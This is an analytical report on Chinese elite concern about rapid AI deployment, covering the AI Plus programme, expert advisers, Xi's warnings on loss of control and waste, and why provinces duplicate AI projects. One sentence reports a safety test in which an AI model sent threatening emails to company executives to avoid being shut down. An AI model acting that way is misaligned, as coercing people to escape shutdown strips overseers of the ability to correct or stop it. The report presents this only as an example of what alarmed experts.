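# Chinese elite concern about unchecked AI acceleration and the limits of institutional coordination

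## China's AI drive and the people who question it

China's government treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a source of economic growth and national strength, and since August 2025 it has had a formal programme to spread AI through industry, science, government and daily life. Many well-placed people in China have doubts. Economists complain that provinces are building the same projects, labour specialists expect job losses, and some leading AI scientists fear systems that people can no longer correct or stop. Xi Jinping, who heads the Chinese Communist Party, has also asked whether every province should go into AI. In *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, Daniel Fu (2025) collected such views and argued that Party elites increasingly recognise the dangers of "an unchecked, accelerationist approach".

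"Party elites" is a loose term for the top leaders and ministers, and the scholars, scientists, executives and official journals with access to them. They do not form one bloc. When an authoritative member of this group publicly acknowledges a danger, that counts as recognition, but it does not by itself imply that any policy has changed.

### The Party, the ministries and the provinces

The Communist Party decides policy in China and the government carries it out. The two have parallel hierarchies from the capital down to small towns. At every level the Party's leader outranks the government's, so a provincial Party secretary outranks the governor. Xi and six others make up the Politburo Standing Committee, the highest decision-making body. It is part of a Politburo of 23, which is part of a Central Committee of 205, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026).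 The Party's second-ranked official, Li Qiang, is premier and runs the State Council, China's cabinet.

Four central agencies matter most for AI. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes and regulates the industry. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) polices online content and the AI services that the public uses. The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is the civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence agency.

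China has 31 province-level regions, 333 municipalities, about 2,800 counties and more than 40,000 townships below the central government. Leaders at each level appoint the leaders one level down, and in *What The West Misunderstands About Power In China*, Ma calls this power the key to holding the system together. Local leaders have a good deal of freedom in economic policy, and they compete for promotion partly by bringing in growth and investment.

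The Oxford Institute for Energy Studies' *Appendix A* on Chinese government structure explains that a province has the same rank as a central ministry. By a long-standing rule, bodies of equal rank cannot give each other binding orders, so a ministry that wants a province to drop a project has to persuade it, take the matter higher, or withhold something it needs. The central government controls some of what provinces need, including approval for any new railway.

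Xi has tried to tighten the arrangement under the name of "top-level design". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Local Policymakers' Strategic Adaptation to Political Centralization* (2024) describes how he gathered authority into larger ministries, merged Party and state duties, and made more use of leading small groups, which are committees of senior officials that coordinate across agencies. Local officials responded by swinging between paralysis and overcompliance. Jaros and Tan argue in *Provincial Power in a Centralizing China* that successive reorganisations, rather than simply weakening provincial governments, have in many ways strengthened them as gatekeepers between the centre and the localities. The two accounts are compatible, because a province can hurry to show zeal for the centre's latest priority and still decide for itself what gets built.

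### What acceleration means

Accelerationist AI policy means pushing AI investment and adoption as fast as possible, in the belief that speed itself solves economic and strategic problems. It is unrelated to the Western philosophical movement of the same name. Its Chinese roots go back at least to Deng Xiaoping, who led the country's market reforms from 1978. In *Shooting the Suns*, Bequelin (2026) traces today's confidence in progress to Deng's idea that technology is a "productive force" in its own right. (In Marxist vocabulary, the productive forces are the labour, tools and knowledge with which a society makes things.) The current slogan, "new quality productive forces" (新质生产力), extends the idea to advanced technology, above all AI. Its supporters describe AI as an engine, or as a lead goose that makes progress easier for every industry behind it. Ji Mo, an economist at DBS Bank whom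 Fu quotes, expects AI to offset part of the damage from an ageing population. The NDRC argued, according to the financial news site cnyes, that wider use of AI will raise demand, shift the economy to new sources of growth and attract foreign investment. It also admitted that suppliers and users of AI were poorly matched and that projects often stalled at the "last mile" before practical use.

Confidence rose sharply in early 2025, when the start-up DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that performed about as well as the best American systems of the day. *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese leaders responded by inviting AI pioneers to high-level Party meetings and encouraging local governments to deploy the technology faster. Singer and Sheehan find that since 2017, leaders had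 loosened control over technology companies when they felt behind and the economy was weak, and tightened it when they felt strong and the economy was growing. In 2025, for the first time in that period, Chinese models were doing well while the economy was not. Private investors were wary, and venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter compared with a year before. State-owned enterprises and local governments took the lead instead, despite heavy debts, so public bodies now carry a good part of the risk.

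The slogan "AI Plus" (人工智能+) was already in circulation by then. Singer and Sheehan called it a "policy meme", a rallying cry that helped officials mobilise resources but gave no ministry a defined task. It became a programme with the State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), dated 21 August and released five days later. The AI Plus initiative covers six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. The State Council set dates for it:

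| Year | Adoption of new-generation smart devices and AI agents | Wider goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | above 70 per cent | broad and deep integration of AI with the six fields |
| 2030 | above 90 per cent | the "intelligent economy" as a major source of growth |
| 2035 | no figure | an intelligent economy and society fully under way |

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks with some independence, and smart devices include phones, cars, robots and wearables. The State Council put both into one percentage without saying how to count them, and it set no figure for productivity or returns on investment. A local government can therefore report success once devices and agents are in use, whether or not they earn back their cost.

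The same document covers several of the critics' worries. The State Council wants officials to assess risks to employment, improve the national layout of computing power, and set up systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. None of these clauses lowers a target or postpones a deadline. The NDRC is to coordinate the programme and provinces are to adapt it to local conditions, but the State Council did not say which province should do what.

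Follow-up plans came quickly. MIIT (2026) and other agencies issued one for manufacturing, and the Chinese Ministry of Education issued its *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) in April 2026. Some local governments went further than the central government had asked. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市推动"人工智能+"行动方案* (2025), an action plan for AI Plus, sets the south-western city targets of over 70 per cent adoption in 2026, a year ahead of the national date, and over 80 per cent in 2027. The Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市"十五五"人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) sets longer-range goals of adoption above 90 per cent by 2030, the same as the national target, and core intelligent industries worth more than 250 billion yuan. Liaoning, in the north-east, had already promised an AI industry of 100 billion yuan by 2027.

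Analysts disagree about how far the leadership's ambitions go beyond adoption. Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, argues that the Party is also pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, contrary to the common view that Beijing cares mainly about practical applications. He argues that the Party sees frontier research and wide deployment as supporting each other. His best evidence is that Beijing's city government adopted measures in 2023 calling for "new paths" to AGI, Shanghai has an explicit AGI programme, and a state-backed AGI institute has operated in the capital since 2020. His reading of the State Council's AI Plus document is less convincing, since the term AGI does not appear in it.

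### Fu's argument and its evidence

Fu published six weeks after Johnson in the same journal, the Jamestown Foundation's *China Brief*. While Johnson describes increasingly centralised planning, Fu describes provinces competing with one another and a growing body of sceptics. Fu sorts their doubts into five kinds: deployment lacks coordination, the technology may fall short of its promise, AI threatens jobs, the expected growth may not arrive, and AI brings social risks that range from deepfake scams to machines more intelligent than people. Fu writes that the Party leadership is "increasingly taking their concerns into account", but cautions that closer oversight may never materialise and that Xi may press ahead regardless because of rivalry with the United States.

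Fu documents each of the five kinds of doubt with named people, but their words are harder to use as evidence about the leadership. Sun Weimin, who says that large models are overhyped, is chief engineer of the CAC, one of the agencies that govern AI. Pan Helin, who warns of overcapacity, sits on an expert committee under MIIT. Xu Chenggang, who doubts that AI can drive growth without wider reforms, is an economist at Stanford. Because Sun is a serving official, his complaint is much better evidence of opinion inside the state than Xu's.

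Some of the speakers also have a commercial interest in what they say. Robin Li said in November 2023 that repeatedly developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build applications, wastes social resources. Li runs Baidu, which already had such a model and would gain if fewer rivals built their own. Qi Xiangdong, who warns of AI-related security threats, chairs a cybersecurity firm with government contracts. Both may well be right, but their warnings are weak evidence of concern unrelated to their business interests.

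Fu's claim is about a change over time, so the dates of the quotations matter too. Xue Lan's remarks come from July 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and concern the difficulty of moving staff between companies and universities. Zeng Yi's warning about superhuman AI dates from June 2023. Most of the other quotations are from 2024 and 2025, but one would expect that of an article written in late 2025 whether or not concern was rising. Fu makes no comparison with earlier years that could show whether it was.

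The survey that Fu cites does not fill the gap. Fu describes scepticism about large language models (systems such as ChatGPT, which learn from enormous amounts of text) as "the prevailing consensus" and refers to survey data released on 12 March 2023, according to which most experts take a negative view of developing them. The study that fits this date and publisher is *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI* (Zeng and Sun, 2023). Zeng and Sun ran their survey between May and July 2021 and asked about "strong AI", meaning AI at or above human level, rather than language models. Of the 1,032 valid respondents, 14 per cent were AI scholars and another 15 per cent worked in AI research and development. Some 77 per cent of all respondents thought that strong AI should be developed, while 68 per cent thought that it would pose an existential risk to humanity. Both figures were slightly higher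 among the 63 participants with academic honours. Fu adds in a note that opinions may have changed since China's first chatbot came out, but the larger problem is that most respondents favoured developing strong AI, even though many worried about the risk.

More recent figures point the same way, although they concern students, not experts. The Jamestown Foundation's *Survey* on AI risk covered 510 students at Tsinghua University and 518 at Peking University in April 2024. It found less support for a pause in AI development than earlier polls of American adults, in which 51 to 61 per cent were in favour.

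Fu's claim about the leadership rests on one remark, Xi's question to officials in July 2025 about whether every province should be developing the same few industries. The remark is strong evidence for one of the five doubts, the one about coordination, and Fu can add a *People's Daily* commentary and official warnings against "blind expansion" under AI Plus. Fu quotes no top leader on jobs, growth or the limits of the technology. Fu could have made a better case on safety, since Singer and Sheehan report that Xi warned a Politburo study session in April 2025 of unprecedented risks and challenges from AI. At the same session he urged the Politburo to seize the initiative and win the advantage, so he evidently sees no contradiction between warning of AI's risks and trying to lead in it.

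### Overhyped, badly organised or too powerful

Fu calls all these people sceptics, but they disagree about what is wrong and therefore about what to do. Some think AI is overhyped, some think China is organising it badly, and some think it is dangerously powerful.

The scientists who complain of hype mostly object to large language models, and they tend to be ambitious for AI as a whole. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, collected statements from leading figures at Chinese institutes and found widespread doubt that such models can reach general intelligence by themselves. Zhu Songchun, whom Fu also quotes as a sceptic, directs the state-backed AGI institute in Beijing that Johnson describes. He compares China's progress on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is the moon. Huang Tiejun, the founder of the Beijing Academy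 of Artificial Intelligence, wants to combine statistical models with robots that learn from their surroundings and with designs that borrow from the brain. The government has largely taken the critics' advice to pursue more kinds of research, and the State Council supports "multi-path technology exploration" in the AI Plus document. The statements Hannas and colleagues collected predate DeepSeek-R1, however, and language models have improved a great deal since.

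Economists who doubt the growth forecasts may accept that the technology works but expect little from it until productivity improves or households spend more. They therefore look to economic reform rather than another kind of AI model.

Critics of how the AI drive is organised use official terms. Duplicate construction (重复建设) means that many localities build the same kind of project without enough demand for all of them. Rushing in headlong (一哄而上) means that localities or firms pile into a favoured industry at the same time. Pan Helin and the AI scientist Tan Tieniu both raise these concerns, as did Xi in his question to the provinces. They want provinces to specialise according to their strengths instead of copying one another. In the remarks Fu quotes, they object to the duplication but do not ask China as a whole to do less with AI.

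Unlike those who call AI hype, some critics consider it dangerously powerful. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner who heads Tsinghua's College of AI, speaks of "existential risks". Zeng Yi told Henshall (2023) that China and the United States "must collaborate", and reported that 91 per cent of respondents in a survey of the Chinese public supported mandatory safety and ethics frameworks for AI models. Far fewer backed a pause in the online survey of 566 people for *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023), by the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, the think tank that Zeng founded. The Jamestown Foundation puts the figure at 27.4 per cent. Critics in this camp usually call for binding rules, international agreements and institutions to study the risks. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes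 one such institution, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which was launched in early 2025.

Some people who question China's AI drive share its aims or assumptions. Zeng warns of AI that surpasses people, and he also leads a team building a general AI platform modelled on the brain, because he thinks language models are the wrong design. Labour economists also expect AI to be powerful, at least in the workplace, but they ask for unemployment insurance, pensions and policies that put employment first. Safety tests on models would not help workers who lose their jobs to systems that work as intended.

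Some of the remedies work against each other. Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* describes two ways AI Plus could go wrong. Local governments that fail to coordinate could waste the money and leave China's economic problems unsolved, or adoption could go so well that it disrupts society faster than the state can manage. Better coordination would prevent the waste, but it would also concentrate money and chips in fewer, stronger projects, which would bring the disruption sooner.

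## How warnings reach the Party leadership

A warning about AI usually starts in a research paper, a lecture or a newspaper interview. It may then reach an expert committee under a ministry, a Politburo lecture or the annual meetings of the legislature, and eventually a speech by Xi or a Party document. Outsiders can see the first and last steps but little in between, because advisers' internal reports are secret and official summaries of leadership meetings give only the conclusions. Most claims about who persuaded whom therefore rest on matching dates and phrases.

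### Scientists and expert committees

Worries about safety began among computer scientists. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, dates the first public signs to about 2020 and emphasizes a 2021 paper on the risks of AGI. Its seven authors included Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, who directs a large state laboratory in Shenzhen. They considered a system that repeatedly improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence, and concluded that the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. The argument was already familiar abroad, but it was notable in China because Gao sat on several high-level advisory bodies and had lectured to the Politburo on AI.

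The paper gave weak advice. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay in a newsletter on Chinese AI, points out that the authors recommended evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give machines human values, then called this extremely difficult and proposed copying a whole human brain in software instead. An official who read the paper would have learned that senior scientists took the danger seriously, but not what to regulate.

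The best-documented link to the leadership is Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua. He chairs the expert committee on AI governance that advises the Ministry of Science and Technology. In September 2021 the committee issued ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Xi introduced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 with an almost identical clause. Sheehan's interpretation is that the phrase rose from one ministry's soft law to a principle that the top leaders endorse. The wording supports this, but it doesn't show who carried the phrase upward. Scientists abroad were demanding the same thing in similar words, so the initiative's drafters could have taken it from them.

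Andrew Yao's standing comes more from prestige than from office. After thirty years at American universities, he returned in 2004 to Tsinghua and set up a highly selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups. In an October 2023 paper, he and Xue joined the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning of large-scale loss of life and even human extinction, and in asking the big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In June 2024 Xi replied publicly to a letter from Yao and praised his years of teaching. Yao evidently has Xi's respect, but the exchange does not show that the two have ever discussed AI risk. Sheehan writes that Yao's word carries weight in policy circles, but this is an informed judgement rather than documented evidence of influence.

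Yao, Xue and Zeng Yi are now all in the leadership of the China AI Safety and Development Association, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI.

Professors have this kind of access partly because company executives do not compete for it. Technology executives often dominate debates on AI policy in the United States, but Sheehan finds that Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape public debate, and that academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies.

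The academics give conflicting advice, however. At the July 2024 World AI Conference, China's main annual AI gathering, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, called for an urgent shift of research towards safety. Zhou wants safety and capability to advance at the same rate, which he calls the "45-degree law" after the line this would form on a graph. His laboratory does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Huang signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He has since said that the right response to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, but Logogram notes that the Beijing institute he chairs has produced little safety research. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of Chinese AI research and chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products,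 stresses present dangers such as fraud with deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio).

The published surveys don't show how many Chinese AI researchers share these worries. The Chinese Academy of Sciences survey that Fu cites, which appears to be Zeng and Sun's, drew most of its respondents from outside AI, and the 2024 poll at Tsinghua and Peking universities covered only students. Officials who want to know what AI researchers think probably hear it from the few scientists who sit on their committees.

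### Lectures, legislators and journals

At a Politburo study session, an outside expert lectures to the Party's top leaders, Xi speaks, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary. DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 session collects short comments by specialists. In it, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society explains that experts use such meetings to inform the leaders, and Xi uses them to show companies and officials what he wants. The sessions are therefore as much a channel for Xi's instructions as for experts' warnings.

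Gao gave the lecture at the first session on AI, in 2018, and Zheng Nanning gave the second in April 2025. The 2018 session produced only a standard phrase about keeping AI "safe, reliable and controllable", though Gao went on to write about catastrophic risk. The stronger warning, with the word "unprecedented", came after Zheng's lecture, which suggests that the lecturers did not shape Xi's language directly. In the DigiChina collection, Helen Toner of Georgetown University describes Zheng as an old-school researcher in computer vision and pattern recognition. She also observes that the official summary does not mention language models, AI agents or AGI. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety, think it plausible but unconfirmed that the most extreme risks were on the agenda.

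Economists and engineers who worry about waste have more public outlets. Some advise ministries, as Pan Helin does at MIIT. Others speak at the "Two Sessions", the annual March meetings of the legislature (the National People's Congress) and a large advisory body (the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference). At the 2025 meetings, Tan Tieniu argued that provinces need not all build the same AI projects, and warned of overcapacity and "a tangle of bad debts". The advisory body's newspaper published Qi Xiangdong's warning about data breaches and deepfake scams.

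Tan's complaint in March did not necessarily lead to Xi's question to the provinces in July, because Xi had made the same point a year before Tan. In March 2024 he told the legislature's delegation from Jiangsu province that localities must not rush in headlong and inflate bubbles as they developed new quality productive forces. Pan's warning, as Fu cites it, and a similar complaint from the Peking University economist Wang Yong both come from a newspaper of 29 August 2025, the month after Xi's question. Both men may have held these views for years, but experts can criticise something more safely once Xi has done so in public, and newspapers then have a reason to call them. Some of the concern that Fu collected may therefore have followed Xi's remark instead of prompting it.

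Party journals also carry scholars' proposals to officials and the leadership's positions to readers. In July 2025 *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal of theory, printed an article by Li Tao of Beijing Normal University that brought the case for putting employment first to an audience of officials. A year later it carried an essay on human control of AI the day before Xi addressed the World AI Conference. Given the timing, the editors were more likely preparing readers for the speech than trying to influence it. At the end of that month, Xue Lan discussed the risks of AI in a *People's Daily* interview, which the newsletter Pekingnology has translated. By then he was helping to explain to the public a position his committee had written down five years earlier.

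### What Xi and the Party have said

Xi and the central Party bodies have issued warnings about safety and about waste on separate occasions, with one partial exception in October 2026.

| Date | Occasion | Subject | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | National Security Commission, chaired by Xi | Safety | Better security governance of online data and AI |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Safety | AI must always remain under human control |
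| March 2024 | Xi to legislators from Jiangsu | Waste | No headlong rush or bubbles in new industries |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Safety | Oversight systems for AI safety |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session | Safety | "Unprecedented" risks; monitoring, warning and emergency response |
| July 2025 | Central Urban Work Conference | Waste | Should every province develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles? |
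| January 2026 | Politburo study session | Safety | Loss of control, in a discussion of future technologies |
| 17 July 2026 | World AI Conference | Safety | Measures to "forestall loss of control" of AI |
| 9 October 2026 | Central Committee and State Council *Opinions* | Both | Monitoring and emergency response; no "involution-style" competition |
| 16 October 2026 | Xi in Inner Mongolia | Waste | Disorderly development is his greatest worry |

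The early statements on safety are hard to interpret, partly because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. In May 2023 the National Security Commission mentioned AI alongside online data, which suggests concern about information and state security at least as much as about machines escaping control. Sheehan interprets the decision of the Third Plenum, a meeting of the Central Committee that sets economic and social policy for about five years, by looking at where it discusses AI. The call to oversee AI safety is in a section on public security, near clauses on natural disasters, food and drugs, and biological hazards, while a separate section covers content made with generative AI. Sheehan concludes that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, not censorship. The official commentaries were less clear. An explainer issued with the decision mentioned jobs,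 privacy and international norms, while a later article in *People's Daily* called for research on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

In April 2025 the language became stronger and more detailed. Wagner and Zhou report in DigiChina's collection that Xi was the first Chinese leader to call the risks of AI unprecedented, and that the summary devoted a whole paragraph to safety, when such texts usually give it a sentence or two. Xi asked for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, but did not name a technology or describe an accident. He also visited Shanghai that month and said AI was on the verge of explosive growth, according to a later speech by Premier Li Qiang reported by Geopolitechs.

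Xi gave his most explicit warning on 17 July 2026, when he attended and addressed the World AI Conference for the first time, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*. In the official English text of his keynote (2026), he asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", spoke of "inherent and secondary risks", and said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, writes in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference that this was Xi's first known AI-specific reference to loss of control (失控). She is less sure what he meant by it. The distinction between inherent and secondary risks might refer to faults in model design, but the *Qiushi* essay from the day before treated human control more broadly, as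 the preservation of human judgement and power.

In that speech, Xi called AI a new engine of world growth, said China's core "smart economy" industries were worth at least 1 trillion yuan, and promised that "this fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability". He did not ask for slower development, and he objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security too far in AI, an evident reference to American restrictions.

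Xi speaks more plainly about waste, and to a domestic audience. In July 2025 he complained to officials at the Central Urban Work Conference that whenever they propose projects it is "always the same few things". He raised the subject again on 16 October 2026 in Ulanqab (乌兰察布), a data-centre hub in Inner Mongolia with abundant wind and solar power, cool air for most of the year and a direct fibre-optic link to Beijing. According to Xinhua's Chinese chronicle of the visit, published the next day, Xi told people there that his greatest worry in developing new quality productive forces, including the industries in which China leads, was disorderly development. He said everyone would rush in together and eventually scatter together, which would do more damage to people's enthusiasm. He was also worried about "involution" (内卷), competition so intense that nobody gains from it, and criticised localities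 that compete blindly without regard to their own conditions.

He did not mention AI in that remark, but it very probably covers AI infrastructure, because earlier in the visit he had named computing power as a field in which China keeps pace with the leaders or is ahead. He praised the speed at which Ulanqab's computing industry had grown, said that it had great potential, and encouraged the city to extend the industrial chain. In his view, Ulanqab has the right conditions for data centres, and he faults places that copy it without having them.

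### How to weigh an official text

The weight of a warning depends first on who gives it. A question from Xi puts every provincial leader under pressure to have an answer ready. A minister's signed essay, such as the one by state security minister Chen Yixin, shows what the head of a powerful agency is willing to put his name to. A professor speaks only for himself until officials take up the point. According to Logogram, experts rarely contradict settled policy in public, and some repeat messages on request, but they have considerable freedom where the leadership has not yet made up its mind, so the issues they choose to raise there are some evidence of what they believe. Most of the statements in the Logogram essay come from Chinese-language speeches to Chinese audiences, so the scientists were probably not performing for foreigners.

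The type of article matters as well as the outlet. Xi's warning in Ulanqab is quoted directly in a long descriptive article by reporters from Xinhua and *People's Daily*, the country's two most authoritative news organisations, and there is no reason to doubt that he said it. But Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026), the English report issued on the day of the visit, omits the warning and reports that Xi asked officials to run completed computing projects efficiently and finish the next ones on schedule. Xinhua's round-up of reactions that evening, in which officials and executives welcomed his support for their industry, also omits it. One of them, Gao Wen, whose laboratory is building one of China's largest AI computing systems, said that Xi's interest gave people in the computing business a sense of mission. A reader who saw only the first day's coverage would have taken the visit as an endorsement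 of expansion.

An article's signature helps show whose views it represents. *People's Daily* prints some commentaries under collective pen names, such as Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China" and appears on articles about foreign affairs. Such a pen name indicates the view of the newspaper's leadership and usually of the officials above it. An article signed by a scholar, whether there or in *Study Times*, the Central Party School's newspaper, shows only that editors found the argument acceptable, which is still informative when the argument is critical.

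The strongest evidence is repetition in documents that officials have to carry out. Xi's request for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response has appeared in two of them. The State Council included it in the AI Plus document four months after the April 2025 study session, and the Central Committee and the State Council repeated it in their joint *Opinions on Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026) on 9 October 2026, so officials cannot dismiss it as a passing remark. But eighteen months after Xi first used the phrase, it still occupied half a sentence, with no agency to run the system, no deadline and no definition of an emergency.

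Xi's criticism of copycat industries also appears, in milder form, in a joint document, the October *Opinions*. In it, the leadership told localities to build complementary clusters of emerging industries suited to local conditions and to avoid "involution-style" competition. AI Plus test bases and showcase projects must also suit local conditions. The document's stated purpose is to speed up the development of new quality productive forces. It requires the full implementation of AI Plus and contains no instruction to cancel anything.

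Quotations from such texts can mislead in either direction. MIRI compiled its memo to show that China is willing to cooperate on AI risk. The memo quotes the sentence about loss of control from Xi's keynote but omits his praise for AI as an engine of growth. It also quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition among countries would lead to a "gray rhino", a large and obvious danger that people ignore. This is a striking remark from a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, but Ding was speaking to a foreign audience about rivalry between countries and did not propose that China restrain its own companies.

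The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* finds that Chinese authorities still concentrate on information security and political content, not on AI that escapes human control. If that is right, by the summer of 2026 Xi's vocabulary had changed faster than the daily work of the agencies under him.

### Why the leaders' language changed

Sheehan's account favours expert persuasion as the explanation. Scientists raised the alarm from about 2020 and became much louder after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and within a year or two some of their phrases appeared in official texts. Both this sequence and the advisers' position in the system fit the explanation. But a phrase could change its meaning on the way to the leadership. In July 2024 Shanghai AI Laboratory and a group of policy advisers published a report that called AI *safety* a global public good, by which they meant that governments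 should pay for risk assessments and testing tools and share them widely. In April 2025 Xi said that *AI* could be a global public good. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, writing for DigiChina, takes this as a sign that Xi had absorbed ideas from international dialogues on AI safety. The wording is similar, but Xi was arguing for spreading the technology, which is a different aim from the scientists'.

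Events abroad clearly influenced the experts. These included the release of ChatGPT and a safety test that Yao described in June 2025, in which an AI model sent threatening emails to company executives to try to avoid being shut down. It is harder to show that any single incident influenced Xi, who mentioned none in his 2026 keynote. China's own progress may have mattered more. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argues in DigiChina's second collection that decision makers regarded the dangers of the most advanced systems as remote while Chinese models lagged, and have become more attentive as those models approach the frontier. This agrees with Singer and Sheehan's finding that leaders tend to tighten control over technology when they feel strong.

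Lu also sees a diplomatic motive, and there is good evidence for one. A country that wants to lead on global AI rules has to talk about the risks that worry other governments. In November 2023, China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk in Britain. The declaration imposed no new duties, and signing it kept China in the international discussions. Xi used his 2026 keynote to present the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new body based in Shanghai. According to the Asia Society, its 29 founding signatories include no major Western democracy. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars.

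Diplomacy explains why Xi spoke of loss of control in front of foreign guests better than it explains the leadership's concern about it. Statements by the National Security Commission and the Third Plenum, and the October 2026 *Opinions*, were addressed mainly to Chinese officials. Xi would also have had little diplomatic reason to raise loss of control with the Politburo, yet Arcesati reports that he did so at a study session in January 2026, six months before he used the term in front of foreign guests.

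The warnings about waste have a simpler cause. Provinces send their project lists to the central government for approval and money, so Xi did not need a scientist to tell him that they were submitting the same ones. China had also been through the same cycle with solar panels and electric vehicles. Xi's question of July 2025 and his remark in Ulanqab fifteen months later concern the same problem. In Ulanqab he said that disorderly development was "still" (还是) what worried him most, so he evidently did not think officials had corrected it.

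## Why provinces build the same AI projects

The central government decides which industries China should favour, but local governments write most of the policies that support them, so one central announcement can lead to hundreds of local plans. Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used language models to sort 3 million government documents from 2000 to 2022. They identified about 770,000 that set industrial policy, meaning measures to change the long-term structure of the economy. The central government issued 13 per cent of these, provinces 45 per cent and cities 39 per cent.

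Even small places have joined in. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) describes plans for a 100-billion-yuan computing park on a barren island in Shatian, a coastal town in Guangdong province. Jiashan, a little-known county on the edge of Shanghai, has opened the first phase of a 5-billion-yuan data centre. Both projects are in rich regions with many potential customers nearby, so they may do well. Local leaders also have reasons to build where customers are unlikely to come.

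### Careers and central signals

Economists often describe local officials' competition for promotion as a tournament. *Political turnover and economic performance* (Li and Zhou, 2005), the classic study, found that top provincial leaders between 1979 and 1995 were more likely to be promoted and less likely to lose their jobs if they had better economic results. Large projects are attractive in such a system because construction adds to output immediately, while the losses may come after the leader who approved the project has moved on.

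Career incentives can also change what officials build. Dutronc-Postel and Zhuang (2022) compared leaders of prefectures, the tier below provinces, who had few rivals for promotion with those who had many. Leaders with fewer rivals had a better chance of promotion, and they sought it by developing real estate and seizing rural land. Construction and GDP grew faster under them, but they invested less in education, public transport and health. The land seizures were also associated with the appearance of "ghost cities".

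Economists disagree about whether growth wins officials promotion. In some data, it predicts promotion poorly after accounting for differences between individual leaders. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) finds that growth still helped officials' careers between 2004 and 2020, but noticeably less in the later years. The researchers traced 115,679 policies through government documents and compared prefectural leaders who were promoted with those who were not. Before 2013, leaders who pioneered new policies were more likely to be promoted, by 8.2 per cent for each additional standard deviation of innovation. That advantage disappeared after 2013, soon after Xi took power. Adopting central policies quickly had made no difference before then, but now each additional standard deviation was associated with a 7.8 per cent higher likelihood of promotion. The number of prefectures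 that adopted a typical central policy within three years nearly tripled, from about ten.

This explains the AI rush better than the older theory does. Officials who need growth have some reason to avoid a project that will earn nothing, but those who need to show enthusiasm for central priorities must have an AI project, because AI is the priority. The leaders of all 31 provinces are responding to the same signal, so strong central control over careers encourages duplication. The study covers prefectures and ends in 2020, so applying it to provinces under AI Plus is an inference, but nothing since then suggests that zeal for central policy now helps careers less.

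Luo and colleagues also found that officials who compete for the same posts are slightly less likely to adopt each other's policies, because a successful policy brings credit to the rival who introduced it. This reluctance fades once the central government endorses a policy. AI has had that endorsement for years, so a governor can build what the neighbouring province is building and present it as obedience to the State Council.

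The places that follow higher governments most closely are often those that a mistake would hurt most. Fang and colleagues found that cities were most likely to copy higher governments' choice of industries when their economies were less developed, their leaders had few connections above them, and competition for promotion was fierce. According to VoxChina's *Laboratories of Autocracy*, an account of Luo and colleagues' research, industrial policies from the top were 18 to 22 per cent less well matched to local industry and private investment, and one result was wind farms in provinces with little wind.

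*Policy Experimentation under Pressure in Contemporary China* (2023) portrays local officials as less obedient. It draws on more than 3,000 local regulations and fieldwork in the cities of Foshan and Ganzhou, and argues that superiors still expect local governments to find new solutions and now punish those that do not. Both accounts suggest that local leaders will build AI projects, since a leader who builds none looks neither loyal nor inventive.

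### Lost land revenue and cheap credit

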